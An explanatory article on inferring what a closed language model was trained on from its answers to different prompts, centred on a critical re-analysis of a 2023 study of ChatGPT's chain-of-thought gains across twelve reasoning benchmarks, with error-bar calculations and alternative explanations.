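# Inferring what a closed language model was tuned on from its responses to different prompts

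## Training recipes and what an API shows of them

A language model's training recipe is the set of datasets, instructions, proportions and stages that its developer used to train it. Companies that sell access to their models through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back, rarely publish the recipe. Outside researchers have therefore tried to infer parts of it from the models' answers, for instance by asking the same questions with different wording around them and comparing the answers.

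Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave three OpenAI models a school problem with no other instructions. A tower has 4 blue blocks, twice as many yellow ones and some red ones, 32 in all; how many are red? ChatGPT set up an equation, simplified it to 12 + R = 32 and arrived at 20. GPT-3, an older model, answered "16 red blocks". Codex, a model for writing code, replied that it was not sure how to solve the problem. A user who sees ChatGPT's answer might reasonably guess that OpenAI trained it to write out its steps on problems like this one. But that guess could mean several different things, and more than one kind of training could have produced the same answer.

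### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions they published in full. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since both occur on web pages.

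In instruction tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on tasks written as instructions with desired responses. A made-up training example could look like this:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Task | A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 of the rolls. How many are left? |
| Instruction | Let's think step by step. |
| Response | Three trays of 12 rolls make 36 rolls. 36 − 20 = 16. The answer is 16. |

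Training on this example makes the response more probable after the task and instruction. The developer could also use the same task with the instruction "Give only the number" and the response "16". A (task, instruction) pair is a task and the wording used with it in training, and the tuning mix is the full collection of tasks, instructions and examples.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built an early instruction-tuning mix for FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and picked a template at random for every example. They also capped each dataset at 30,000 examples to keep the large ones from dominating. A model tuned on only the inputs and outputs, without the instructions, did substantially worse on new kinds of task.

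Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes the responses itself and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's preferences between responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that this stage followed pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the two halves of the process, a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that computes weight updates from them. Nobody has to write worked solutions. If attempts that show working are correct more often, training will favor showing it, and that alone could explain why a model solves the blocks problem step by step.

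The order of training stages varies between developers. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before the preference stage and a further alignment stage at the end. The RL-Zero variant of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

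The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and instruction tuning, and deliberately included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning. So even the RL-Zero variant, which had no instruction-tuning stage, had already been trained on instructions. OpenAI likewise included part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. An outsider who finds signs of a dataset in a model's answers therefore usually learns little about which stage the developer used it in.

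Not every stage of tuning is visible in a model's responses. The Instruct variant of Olmo 3, which its developers meant for short and direct answers, went through the same stage of tuning on long reasoning as the Think variant. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that this improved its math and code without making its outputs longer. A later stage included preference data that encouraged concise responses, which would tend to hide the earlier training further. Someone who judged the model by the length of its answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had never trained on long reasoning.

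### Zero-shot prompts and chains of thought

A model's answer depends on the prompt as well as on its training. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, call a prompt few-shot if it contains a few solved examples of the task and zero-shot if it contains none. The blocks problem by itself is a zero-shot prompt.

A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of intermediate reasoning steps written out before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used few-shot prompts to get models to write such chains. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Their prompt includes the steps (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), while an ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 11. A sufficiently large model then writes similar steps for the next question.

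Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not necessary. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model reason. They then sent a second prompt containing the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number they could score. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

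The CoT gain is a model's accuracy when instructed to write out its steps minus its accuracy on the same questions without that instruction. The gain can hint at how a model was trained, because a model that already writes out its steps has little to gain from being asked to. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction barely helped ChatGPT on arithmetic but helped a good deal on some other tasks. They proposed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic with such an instruction.

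Readers can interpret a CoT gain only if they know the exact baseline prompt it was measured against. The baseline prompts of Kojima and colleagues also ended in an answer phrase, and the choice of phrase changed the results a great deal. On a task about tracking coin flips, baseline accuracy was 12.8% with a phrase fitted to the answer format and 53.8% with a plain "The answer is". The CoT gain was 78.6 points with the fitted phrase and 34.0 with the plain one. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the same change of phrase took the gain from 42.1 points to minus 2.0. A bare question with no answer phrase, like the blocks problem, is a third kind of baseline.

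### Four claims about the training data

Most benchmarks come in two parts, a training split that developers may train on and a test split for scoring. Someone who says that a developer trained a model "on GSM8K" may mean any of the following:

- The test questions were in the training data.
- The training split was in the training data.
- Tasks of the same kind were in the training data, from whatever source.
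- The task was in the training data together with a particular instruction, such as "Let's think step by step".

Training data can include a test question without the rest of its dataset, for example when a web page quotes the question. A developer can also train a model on a million arithmetic problems without using any from GSM8K.

Test questions in the training data, known as contamination, do the most damage to a benchmark, because a model may then reproduce an answer without working it out. Contamination can be accidental, as when OpenAI discovered that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had got into GPT-4's training data, and dropped the benchmark from its results. A thorough check requires access to the training data, which an API customer doesn't have. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), the developers compared all 1,535 of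 their training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

Training on a benchmark's training split is ordinary practice, not misconduct. OpenAI did it openly with GPT-4 and checked separately for test questions in the training data. It still matters when comparing GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K with the score of a model that wasn't trained on that split.

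Exposure to the same kind of task is harder to detect than contamination and may affect scores more. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data (about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K).

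A further experiment suggests that practice with multiple choice explains the newer models' lead better than leaked test questions do. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no apparent advantage under the usual scoring, which treats each possible answer as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the advantage appeared. Memorized questions should have helped in both formats. The evidence is indirect, since most recent developers had not released their pretraining data, and anyone who can only send prompts cannot use the fine-tuning remedy.

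The claim that a model was tuned on a particular instruction is the most specific, and the blocks example does little to support it. A developer could tune a model on thousands of word problems with worked solutions without ever including the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the model would probably still write out its working. Inferring that the instruction was in the tuning data requires evidence about the wording itself.

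### What counts as unseen

To claim that a model never saw a task, one also has to decide how similar a training example must be to count as the same task. Wei and colleagues faced this with FLAN because they wanted to show that instruction tuning helps on tasks outside the tuning mix. Some earlier work had called a task unseen if the same dataset did not occur in training. For FLAN, the researchers sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning mix contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test, leaving that cluster out of the tuning mix.

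The two definitions can classify the same dataset differently. If a model was tuned on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, but not on GSM8K, then GSM8K is unseen by the looser rule but seen by FLAN's, provided that both datasets are in the same cluster. Grouping datasets into clusters also takes judgment. When the researchers tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. Even the strict rule covers only the tuning data. FLAN's pretraining data included web documents, dialog and Wikipedia, which may contain examples of almost any common task.

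Good performance on a task is weak evidence that the task was in the tuning mix. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in the zero-shot setting, and all 25 were unseen under the strict rule.

### Levels of access and kinds of inference

With black-box access, an investigator can send prompts and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights, training data or token probabilities. Gray-box access adds the token probabilities, though some authors call both kinds of access black-box. These probabilities can show that a passage is unusually predictable to the model even when its written reply is unremarkable.

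Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues distinguish two older forms, one that uses the model's confidence scores and one that uses only its final labels. Researchers developed both largely on image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues give two reasons why language models are harder to test. The training data are far larger (499 billion tokens for GPT-3, against 14 million images in ImageNet), and a language model can produce an unlimited variety of outputs, while a classifier picks from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues therefore propose looking for whole datasets rather than single records.

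They call this dataset inference, and define it as follows. Let the training corpus be

C = {D₁, D₂, …, D_N} ∪ {I₁, I₂, …, I_N},

where each D is a dataset and each I an instruction. Given a dataset Dᵢ, the investigator tries to verify whether Dᵢ ∈ C or Iᵢ ∈ C.

The "or" is a weakness because a positive result could mean that training included the dataset, the instruction, or both. Even "both" would not show that the dataset was used with that particular instruction, because C is a plain union and does not record which instruction went with which dataset. A developer might have used "Let's think step by step" only on logic puzzles and GSM8K only with "Solve this problem". Both the dataset and the instruction would then be in C, though the model was never trained on them together. The stronger claim requires defining the corpus as a set of pairs (Dᵢ, Iⱼ) and testing whether the particular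 pair belongs to it.

### Who wants to know

Evaluators have the most direct interest in what a model was trained on, because a benchmark score means something different if the model was trained on the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that model rankings on MMLU and GSM8K changed significantly once every model had the same preparation. Auditors have wider concerns. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers and policy organizations told the court that undisclosed training data can hide personal information and copyrighted or illegal material, as well as contamination. Rights holders want to know about individual works. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained Grok on one of her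 drawings.

Developers say they withhold training details mainly to keep them from competitors. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety when it left GPT-4's dataset construction and training method out of the technical report. xAI is suing to overturn California's disclosure law and argues in a motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, that the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

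From that point of view, a successful inference from outputs is a leak, and Chen and colleagues use the phrase "pretraining recipe leakage". How serious the leak is depends on how specific the inferred information is. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that trade secret claims are easier to establish for specifics, such as the exact recipe for a food product, than for general descriptions. The fact that a developer filters its data reveals little, but Hattingh thinks that how it divides particular datasets between pretraining and later stages might be a trade secret.

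## Comparing prompts across tasks: the 2023 ChatGPT study

In April 2023, Chen and colleagues published a prompt comparison that needs only black-box access. They gave ChatGPT the questions from twelve benchmarks with three different prompts, and based their inference about its arithmetic training on the benchmarks where "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy.

The paper's own tables support this inference less well than one might expect. Most of the problems are visible without any new experiments.

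### Three prompts

In the notation below, M(X) is the text the model returns for prompt X, and square brackets join pieces of text. Q is the question and I is the CoT instruction. T is an answer phrase, which Chen and colleagues call trigger words. R is whatever the model writes first, and A is the answer the investigator scores.

| Condition | Queries |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger words | A = M([Q; T]) |
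| No instruction | R = M(Q), then A = M([Q; R; T]) |
| CoT instruction | R = M([Q; I]), then A = M([Q; I; R; T]) |

A prompt with trigger words ends where the answer should begin, so the model has little room to work anything out first. When there is no instruction, the model can reply at any length and in any form. The third condition differs from the second only in explicitly requesting steps.

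The first version of the paper shortens the no-instruction condition to A = M(Q), but anyone repeating the test also needs the second query. Kojima and colleagues, whose answer phrases Chen and colleagues borrowed, scored math questions by taking the first number in the model's final text. Applied to ChatGPT's full answer to the blocks problem, that rule would give 4, the count of blue blocks, instead of the correct answer, 20, which comes near the end.

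The design allows the gain from CoT to be measured in two ways. The gain over no instruction shows what the explicit request adds. The gain over trigger words also includes whatever the model loses when the prompt asks for an answer straight away. The two gains are about the same on some tasks and differ by 30 points on others.

### Twelve datasets

Chen and colleagues used the same datasets that Kojima and colleagues had used for an older model. Six contain arithmetic word problems: MultiArith, GSM8K, AQuA (algebra with five answer options), SVAMP, AddSub and SingleEq. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA depend on everyday knowledge. In Last Letter, the model has to join the last letters of four names. In Coin Flip, it has to say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. In Date Understanding, it works out a date from a short text, and in Tracking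 Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps.

The table gives ChatGPT's accuracies in percent and the gains in percentage points. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, so the 95% sampling margins shown were calculated from the accuracies and the numbers of questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Trigger words | No instruction | CoT instruction | CoT gain over no instruction | CoT gain over trigger words |
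| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 600 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 | +4.2 ± 2.7 | +17.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 | −1.4 ± 3.3 | +30.4 |
| AQuA | 254 | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | +0.4 ± 8.7 | +22.8 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 | −3.0 ± 3.5 | +1.4 |
| AddSub | 395 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 | −5.5 ± 5.0 | −4.5 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 | −0.9 ± 3.6 | +2.0 |
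| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 | −4.9 ± 3.6 | −5.7 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 | +0.4 ± 2.9 | −7.2 |
| Last Letter | 500 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 | +67.8 ± 4.2 | +69.4 |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 | +14.0 ± 5.4 | +2.6 |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 | +2.7 ± 6.6 | +24.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | 750 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 | +31.2 ± 4.8 | +28.2 |

The paper has a few small discrepancies that don't affect its argument. For Last Letter without an instruction, a bar chart shows 3.2% but the results table has 2.6%. For Date Understanding with trigger words, the chart shows 46.7% and the table has 46.07%. The list of datasets includes "SingleOp", while the results have "SingleEQ". The dataset is probably SingleEq, because the paper's count of 508 questions matches the size of SingleEq in Kojima and colleagues' work.

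The Coin Flip scores are stranger because they are below chance. Each question has two possible answers, and Kojima and colleagues' procedure for making the dataset chooses each flip at random, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 50%. ChatGPT scored 20.0% without an instruction and 34.0% with one. It may have got the puzzle systematically wrong, or many of its replies may have contained neither a yes nor a no. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so part of the 14-point gain could come from more replies containing a yes or no.

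### From accuracies to training data

Chen and colleagues begin by comparing ChatGPT with an older model, which they label GPT-3. The instruction "Let's think step by step" had greatly raised the older model's accuracy on MultiArith and GSM8K. ChatGPT already did well on both without the instruction, and it wrote out its steps unasked. The researchers hypothesize that ChatGPT had memorized the instruction for arithmetic tasks and produces the steps by itself once it recognizes a question as arithmetic.

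The researchers draw the opposite conclusion for puzzles such as Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. They observe that ChatGPT tends to leave out the steps on these tasks unless the prompt requests them, and that requesting them raises its accuracy. They write that its training therefore may not have included those tasks along with CoT prompting. Kojima and colleagues had reasoned similarly about older models, taking large improvements across many tasks as a sign that those models were unlikely to be simply memorizing.

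Chen and colleagues hypothesize that ChatGPT's training included some arithmetic datasets, and also that it included CoT prompting. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4's training included GSM8K and MATH data, and conjecture that ChatGPT was trained on some of that data too. But the experiment can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because they don't predict different results in any of its conditions. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to write steps for every math problem, without using any of the six datasets, the accuracies could be the same.

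Their wording is mostly cautious. They call the conclusion "plausible", "suspect" data leakage, and list identifying training datasets as a problem for future work. But the abstract says that "one can verify whether a dataset and instruction were used in training ChatGPT", and the introduction states as a finding that the tasks which still need CoT prompting "are not included in the pre-training stage". The results don't justify the second claim, since a model can train on a task and still do better when prompted to give steps.

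They are also unsure which stage of training caused the memorization. The first version attributes it to instruction tuning in the abstract and introduction, but to pretraining in the main analysis. A revised version settles on instruction tuning, although the main results are the same. It's hard to see how those results could distinguish between the two stages, because all three conditions query the model after all its training is finished.

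There is little evidence for the claim that ChatGPT writes steps unasked on arithmetic and omits them on the puzzles. Chen and colleagues print one example of each, the blocks problem and a question about three people swapping balls. On the ball question, ChatGPT wrongly answered "(A) brown ball" without showing any steps. With the CoT instruction, it traced the swaps and correctly answered red. Chen and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT wrote steps on each dataset. They could have counted this from the replies they had already collected, and the count would measure the behavior more directly than accuracy does.

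### Sampling error

A CoT gain of −1.4 points on GSM8K and one of +2.7 on Date Understanding may be the same result apart from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For GSM8K without an instruction, the standard error is √(0.758 × 0.242/1319) = 0.0118, or 1.18 percentage points. If we treat two accuracies as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error.

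| | GSM8K | Date Understanding | Shuffled Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 1,319 | 369 | 750 |
| SE, no instruction | 1.18 | 2.43 | 1.63 |
| SE, CoT instruction | 1.20 | 2.37 | 1.80 |
| CoT gain over no instruction | −1.4 | +2.7 | +31.2 |
| SE of the gain | 1.68 | 3.39 | 2.43 |
| 95% interval | −4.7 to +1.9 | −3.9 to +9.3 | +26.4 to +36.0 |

The gain on Shuffled Objects is far outside the range of sampling error, but the intervals for GSM8K and Date Understanding both include zero. Since the inference depends on tasks behaving differently, it is more important to compare these two gains with each other. They differ by 4.1 points, with a standard error of √(1.68² + 3.39²) ≈ 3.8, so these data give no good reason to put the two tasks in different groups.

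These intervals are probably too wide, because ChatGPT answered the same questions in both conditions. Miller recommends calculating the difference for each question first and then the standard error of those differences. With right-or-wrong scoring, only the questions whose result changes contribute. If b questions go from wrong to right and c go from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is approximately

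SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Chen and colleagues don't report b and c, but one can recover the totals. ChatGPT answered 251 of the 369 date questions correctly without the instruction and 261 with it, a gain of ten. For the interval to exclude zero, the model would have to be very stable, with no more than 26 answers changing between the two conditions, for example 18 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong.

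*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models and finds that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one of the two accuracies. Using this as a rule of thumb where per-question results are missing would shrink the interval for Date Understanding to about −2.1 to +7.5 and the one for GSM8K to about −3.7 to +0.9. Both still include zero, and the two gains remain statistically indistinguishable. The rule comes from different models answering the same questions, so applying it to one model with two prompts is an approximation, and the true standard error may be smaller.

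On MultiArith, the instruction raised accuracy by 4.2 points out of a possible 8.2, a gain that sampling error doesn't easily explain. On AddSub, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, just outside the margin of error. Chen and colleagues interpret such declines as a sign that the instruction is redundant on arithmetic, but a redundant instruction should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these problems with this instruction, the prompt that contains it would match the training examples most closely and should do at least as well as the bare question. The decline counts only slightly against that hypothesis, though, because with twelve datasets, one borderline decline could easily be chance.

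Sampling margins also leave out the error from choosing one prompt wording over another. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this error does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Chen and colleagues used a single CoT instruction throughout. When Kojima and colleagues tried several on MultiArith with the older model, "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7%, "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5% and "Let's think" gave 57.5%. Differences of that size would far exceed the margins in the table, though ChatGPT may have been less sensitive to wording than the older model.

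### Date Understanding behaves like GSM8K

Accuracy follows almost the same pattern on Date Understanding (46.1%, 68.0% and 70.7%) as on GSM8K (44.0%, 75.8% and 74.4%). It is low with trigger words, rises by more than 20 points without them, and then changes little when the CoT instruction is added. Chen and colleagues nevertheless count GSM8K among the tasks that ChatGPT probably trained on with CoT, and Date Understanding among the puzzles it may not have seen with CoT.

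The reason seems to be that they judged the tasks by category. Their tables group Date Understanding with Shuffled Objects under "other reasoning tasks", and they discuss that group together with the symbolic tasks. Date Understanding therefore gets the same verdict as Shuffled Objects and Last Letter, even though it doesn't show their huge gains over no instruction.

A stricter rule would not fix the classification. Suppose an investigator reports a task as "seen with CoT" whenever its gain over no instruction is below some threshold. MultiArith gained 4.2 points, so a threshold high enough to include all six arithmetic datasets would also include Date Understanding, which gained 2.7. Measuring the gain as a share of the errors made without the instruction makes the problem worse, because the instruction removed about half of ChatGPT's errors on MultiArith and only about a twelfth on Date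 Understanding.

CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA would pass the same threshold, with gains of −4.9 and +0.4, but Chen and colleagues don't conclude that ChatGPT was trained on these datasets with CoT. They note that the instruction also lowers the older model's accuracy on commonsense tasks, and suggest, as earlier work did, that accuracy doesn't properly reflect the reasoning on such tasks. This is sensible, but it means a small gain is informative only on tasks where the instruction should help a model that lacks the training in question.

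Three of the arithmetic datasets fail that condition. Measured against trigger words, the older model gained 3.4 points on SingleEq and 3.3 on SVAMP and lost 2.6 on AddSub. Kojima and colleagues had expected little gain on SingleEq and AddSub, because their problems don't need several steps. ChatGPT's flat results on these three datasets would be expected with or without special training. The argument about arithmetic therefore rests on MultiArith, GSM8K and AQuA. Of these, MultiArith has a clear gain, and AQuA has a margin of almost nine points on either side.

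How much ChatGPT's score drops when trigger words are added is arguably a better clue to whether it was writing steps unasked. Compared with no instruction, trigger words lowered its score by 31.8 points on GSM8K, 22.4 on AQuA, 21.9 on Date Understanding and 12.8 on MultiArith. They lowered it by no more than 4.4 points on any other dataset. ChatGPT was probably already working through the problems in these four datasets when the prompt let it, and needed to do so to answer well. Date Understanding therefore groups with the arithmetic datasets on this measure too. One could extend the hypothesis to say that OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on date puzzles with CoT, or conclude that ChatGPT writes steps on many kinds of question for reasons unrelated to particular datasets. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

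### The baseline changes the verdict

Chen and colleagues also write that the CoT instruction does significantly better than trigger words for GPT-3, "in contrast to the observation in ChatGPT". This contrast does not hold in their own results for the harder arithmetic datasets, where ChatGPT scored higher with the CoT instruction than with trigger words by 30.4 points on GSM8K, 22.8 on AQuA and 17.0 on MultiArith.

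If a large gain suggests that a task was absent from training, GSM8K appears present when judged by its gain over no instruction (−1.4 points) but absent when judged by its gain over trigger words (+30.4). Its gain over trigger words is even larger than that of Shuffled Objects, which Chen and colleagues think ChatGPT may not have seen with CoT. Coin Flip has a clear gain over no instruction but almost none over trigger words, so using the second comparison would move it from the absent group to the present one.

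The training data is the same in both comparisons, and only the baseline differs. The bare question is the better baseline for testing the memorization hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about what ChatGPT does when nobody asks for steps. But the contrast with GPT-3 depends on the baseline with trigger words. Kojima and colleagues' main results for GPT-3 include only trigger words and the CoT instruction, and Chen and colleagues' GPT-3 rows are identical to those results on all twelve datasets. The paper therefore has no GPT-3 accuracy for the bare question, so readers can't tell whether GPT-3 would also have done better without trigger words.

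A fair comparison has to use the gain over trigger words for both models. The last column of the next table comes from *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, in which Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separately ran ChatGPT on the same twelve datasets, with trigger words and with the CoT instruction.

| Dataset | Older model ("GPT-3") | ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT, Qin and colleagues |
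| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | +61.0 | +17.0 | +16.0 |
| GSM8K | +30.3 | +30.4 | +55.1 |
| AQuA | +11.1 | +22.8 | +25.5 |
| SVAMP | +3.3 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| AddSub | −2.6 | −4.5 | −5.1 |
| SingleEq | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | −4.2 | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| StrategyQA | +42.1 | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Last Letter | +57.4 | +69.4 | +69.8 |
| Coin Flip | +78.6 | +2.6 | +44.0 |
| Date Understanding | +18.2 | +24.6 | +24.6 |
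| Shuffled Objects | +21.1 | +28.2 | +27.1 |

On GSM8K, the two models gained nearly the same amount, 30.3 and 30.4 points. On AQuA, ChatGPT gained about twice as much as GPT-3. Of the six arithmetic datasets, only MultiArith shows the sharp drop in CoT gain that the argument depends on. ChatGPT already scored 79.0% there with trigger words, so it could gain at most 21 points. The supposed contrast between the models on arithmetic comes largely from measuring GPT-3's gains against trigger words and ChatGPT's against the bare question.

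The older model, text-davinci-002, is also a poor stand-in for one without instruction tuning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, relays OpenAI's statement that it trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had given the top rating. The study therefore compares two tuned models with different and mostly undisclosed tuning data, so even a real difference in CoT gain would not show that tuning on arithmetic with CoT caused it.

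### A second run of the same test

Qin and colleagues' accuracies are mostly within a few points of Chen and colleagues', which is reassuring because the two teams worked separately with a commercial model. Qin and colleagues found exactly the same gain on Date Understanding, though both of their accuracies on that task were about two points higher.

The two studies differ widely on two results. With trigger words, ChatGPT scored 44.0% on GSM8K in Chen and colleagues' study and 23.8% in Qin and colleagues' study. With the CoT instruction, it scored 34.0% on Coin Flip in the first study and 65.8% in the second. With 1,319 questions in GSM8K and 500 in Coin Flip, these gaps are too large to be sampling error. The teams may have used different versions of ChatGPT, different sampling settings or different rules for extracting the answer. Qin and colleagues name the model as gpt-3.5-turbo, but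 the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper gives neither a model version nor sampling settings. Anyone repeating the procedure should record all of these and keep the raw replies, because discrepancies like these can't be traced without them.

Qin and colleagues didn't run the no-instruction condition, so their results can't confirm the comparison that the training inference mainly depends on. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) provide some support for the behavior itself in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*. They constructed 401 arithmetic expressions, such as products and logarithms, and found that ChatGPT tended to explain its calculations unless they used a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell it to act as a calculator. Because these were bare expressions rather than word problems from the six datasets, ChatGPT's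 habit of showing its work evidently extended beyond those datasets, so it is a weak clue to whether any one of them was in the training data.

The same procedure would probably be less informative on later models. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that a CoT instruction improved average performance modestly on models without built-in reasoning and only marginally on reasoning models. If nearly every task has a small CoT gain, a small gain no longer shows which tasks a developer trained on.

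## Other explanations for a difference between prompts

Chen and colleagues never write out in full the argument that takes them from ChatGPT's answers to its training. It seems to need three premises:

1. A model tuned on a (task, instruction) pair will follow the instruction on that task even when the prompt leaves it out.
2. Little else makes a model do so.
3. ChatGPT writes out its steps on arithmetic when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

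If all three premises are true, OpenAI probably tuned ChatGPT on arithmetic with a CoT instruction. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for the third premise and assume the first. They don't discuss the second, although the argument depends mostly on it.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let H be the hypothesis that the developer tuned the model on the pair, and let S be the observation that the model writes steps unasked. Then

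P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)].

The first premise makes P(S | H) large and the second makes P(S | not H) small. Suppose, for illustration, that P(S | H) is 0.9. If only 5% of models without such tuning would write the steps anyway, the observation multiplies the odds of H by 18, and someone who started at even odds ends up about 95% sure. If 60% would, it multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the same person ends up 60% sure. Raising P(S | H) from 0.9 to 1 barely changes either result.

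The first premise is also uncertain, because the Instruct variant of Olmo 3 was trained on long reasoning and still gave short answers. But this mostly weakens the reverse inference, that a model wasn't trained on reasoning because its answers don't show steps.

Investigators often measure the CoT gain instead of counting steps, and treat a small gain as a sign that the model was already writing steps. But the gain can also be small when the model writes no steps in either condition, or when steps make no difference to the answer. An alternative explanation can therefore account for a small gain without any unasked steps, or for unasked steps without the training pair.

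### Tasks where steps don't help

The simplest explanation for a small gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is that writing out steps never helped much on that kind of task. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answers, spread across 110 papers. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

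They then ran 14 models from seven developers on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Type of task | Direct answer | CoT instruction | CoT gain over direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning (e.g. murder mysteries) | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |

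CoT mainly helps a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the intermediate results, according to Sprague and colleagues. Few commonsense questions involve a calculation, which would explain why CoT brings only small gains on them. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. This is a better explanation than tuning. If every small gain were a sign of tuning, all seven developers would have to have tuned their models on commonsense questions with CoT and neglected math, which is hardly believable.

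The gains on math are large partly because the baseline prompt told the models to answer immediately. GPT-4o went from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model from 18.5% to 85.4%. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default on reasoning problems, so these gains measure how much accuracy the models lose when the prompt suppresses the steps. They would be much smaller if the baseline prompt contained only the question. They don't suggest that the developers left worked math out of the tuning data.

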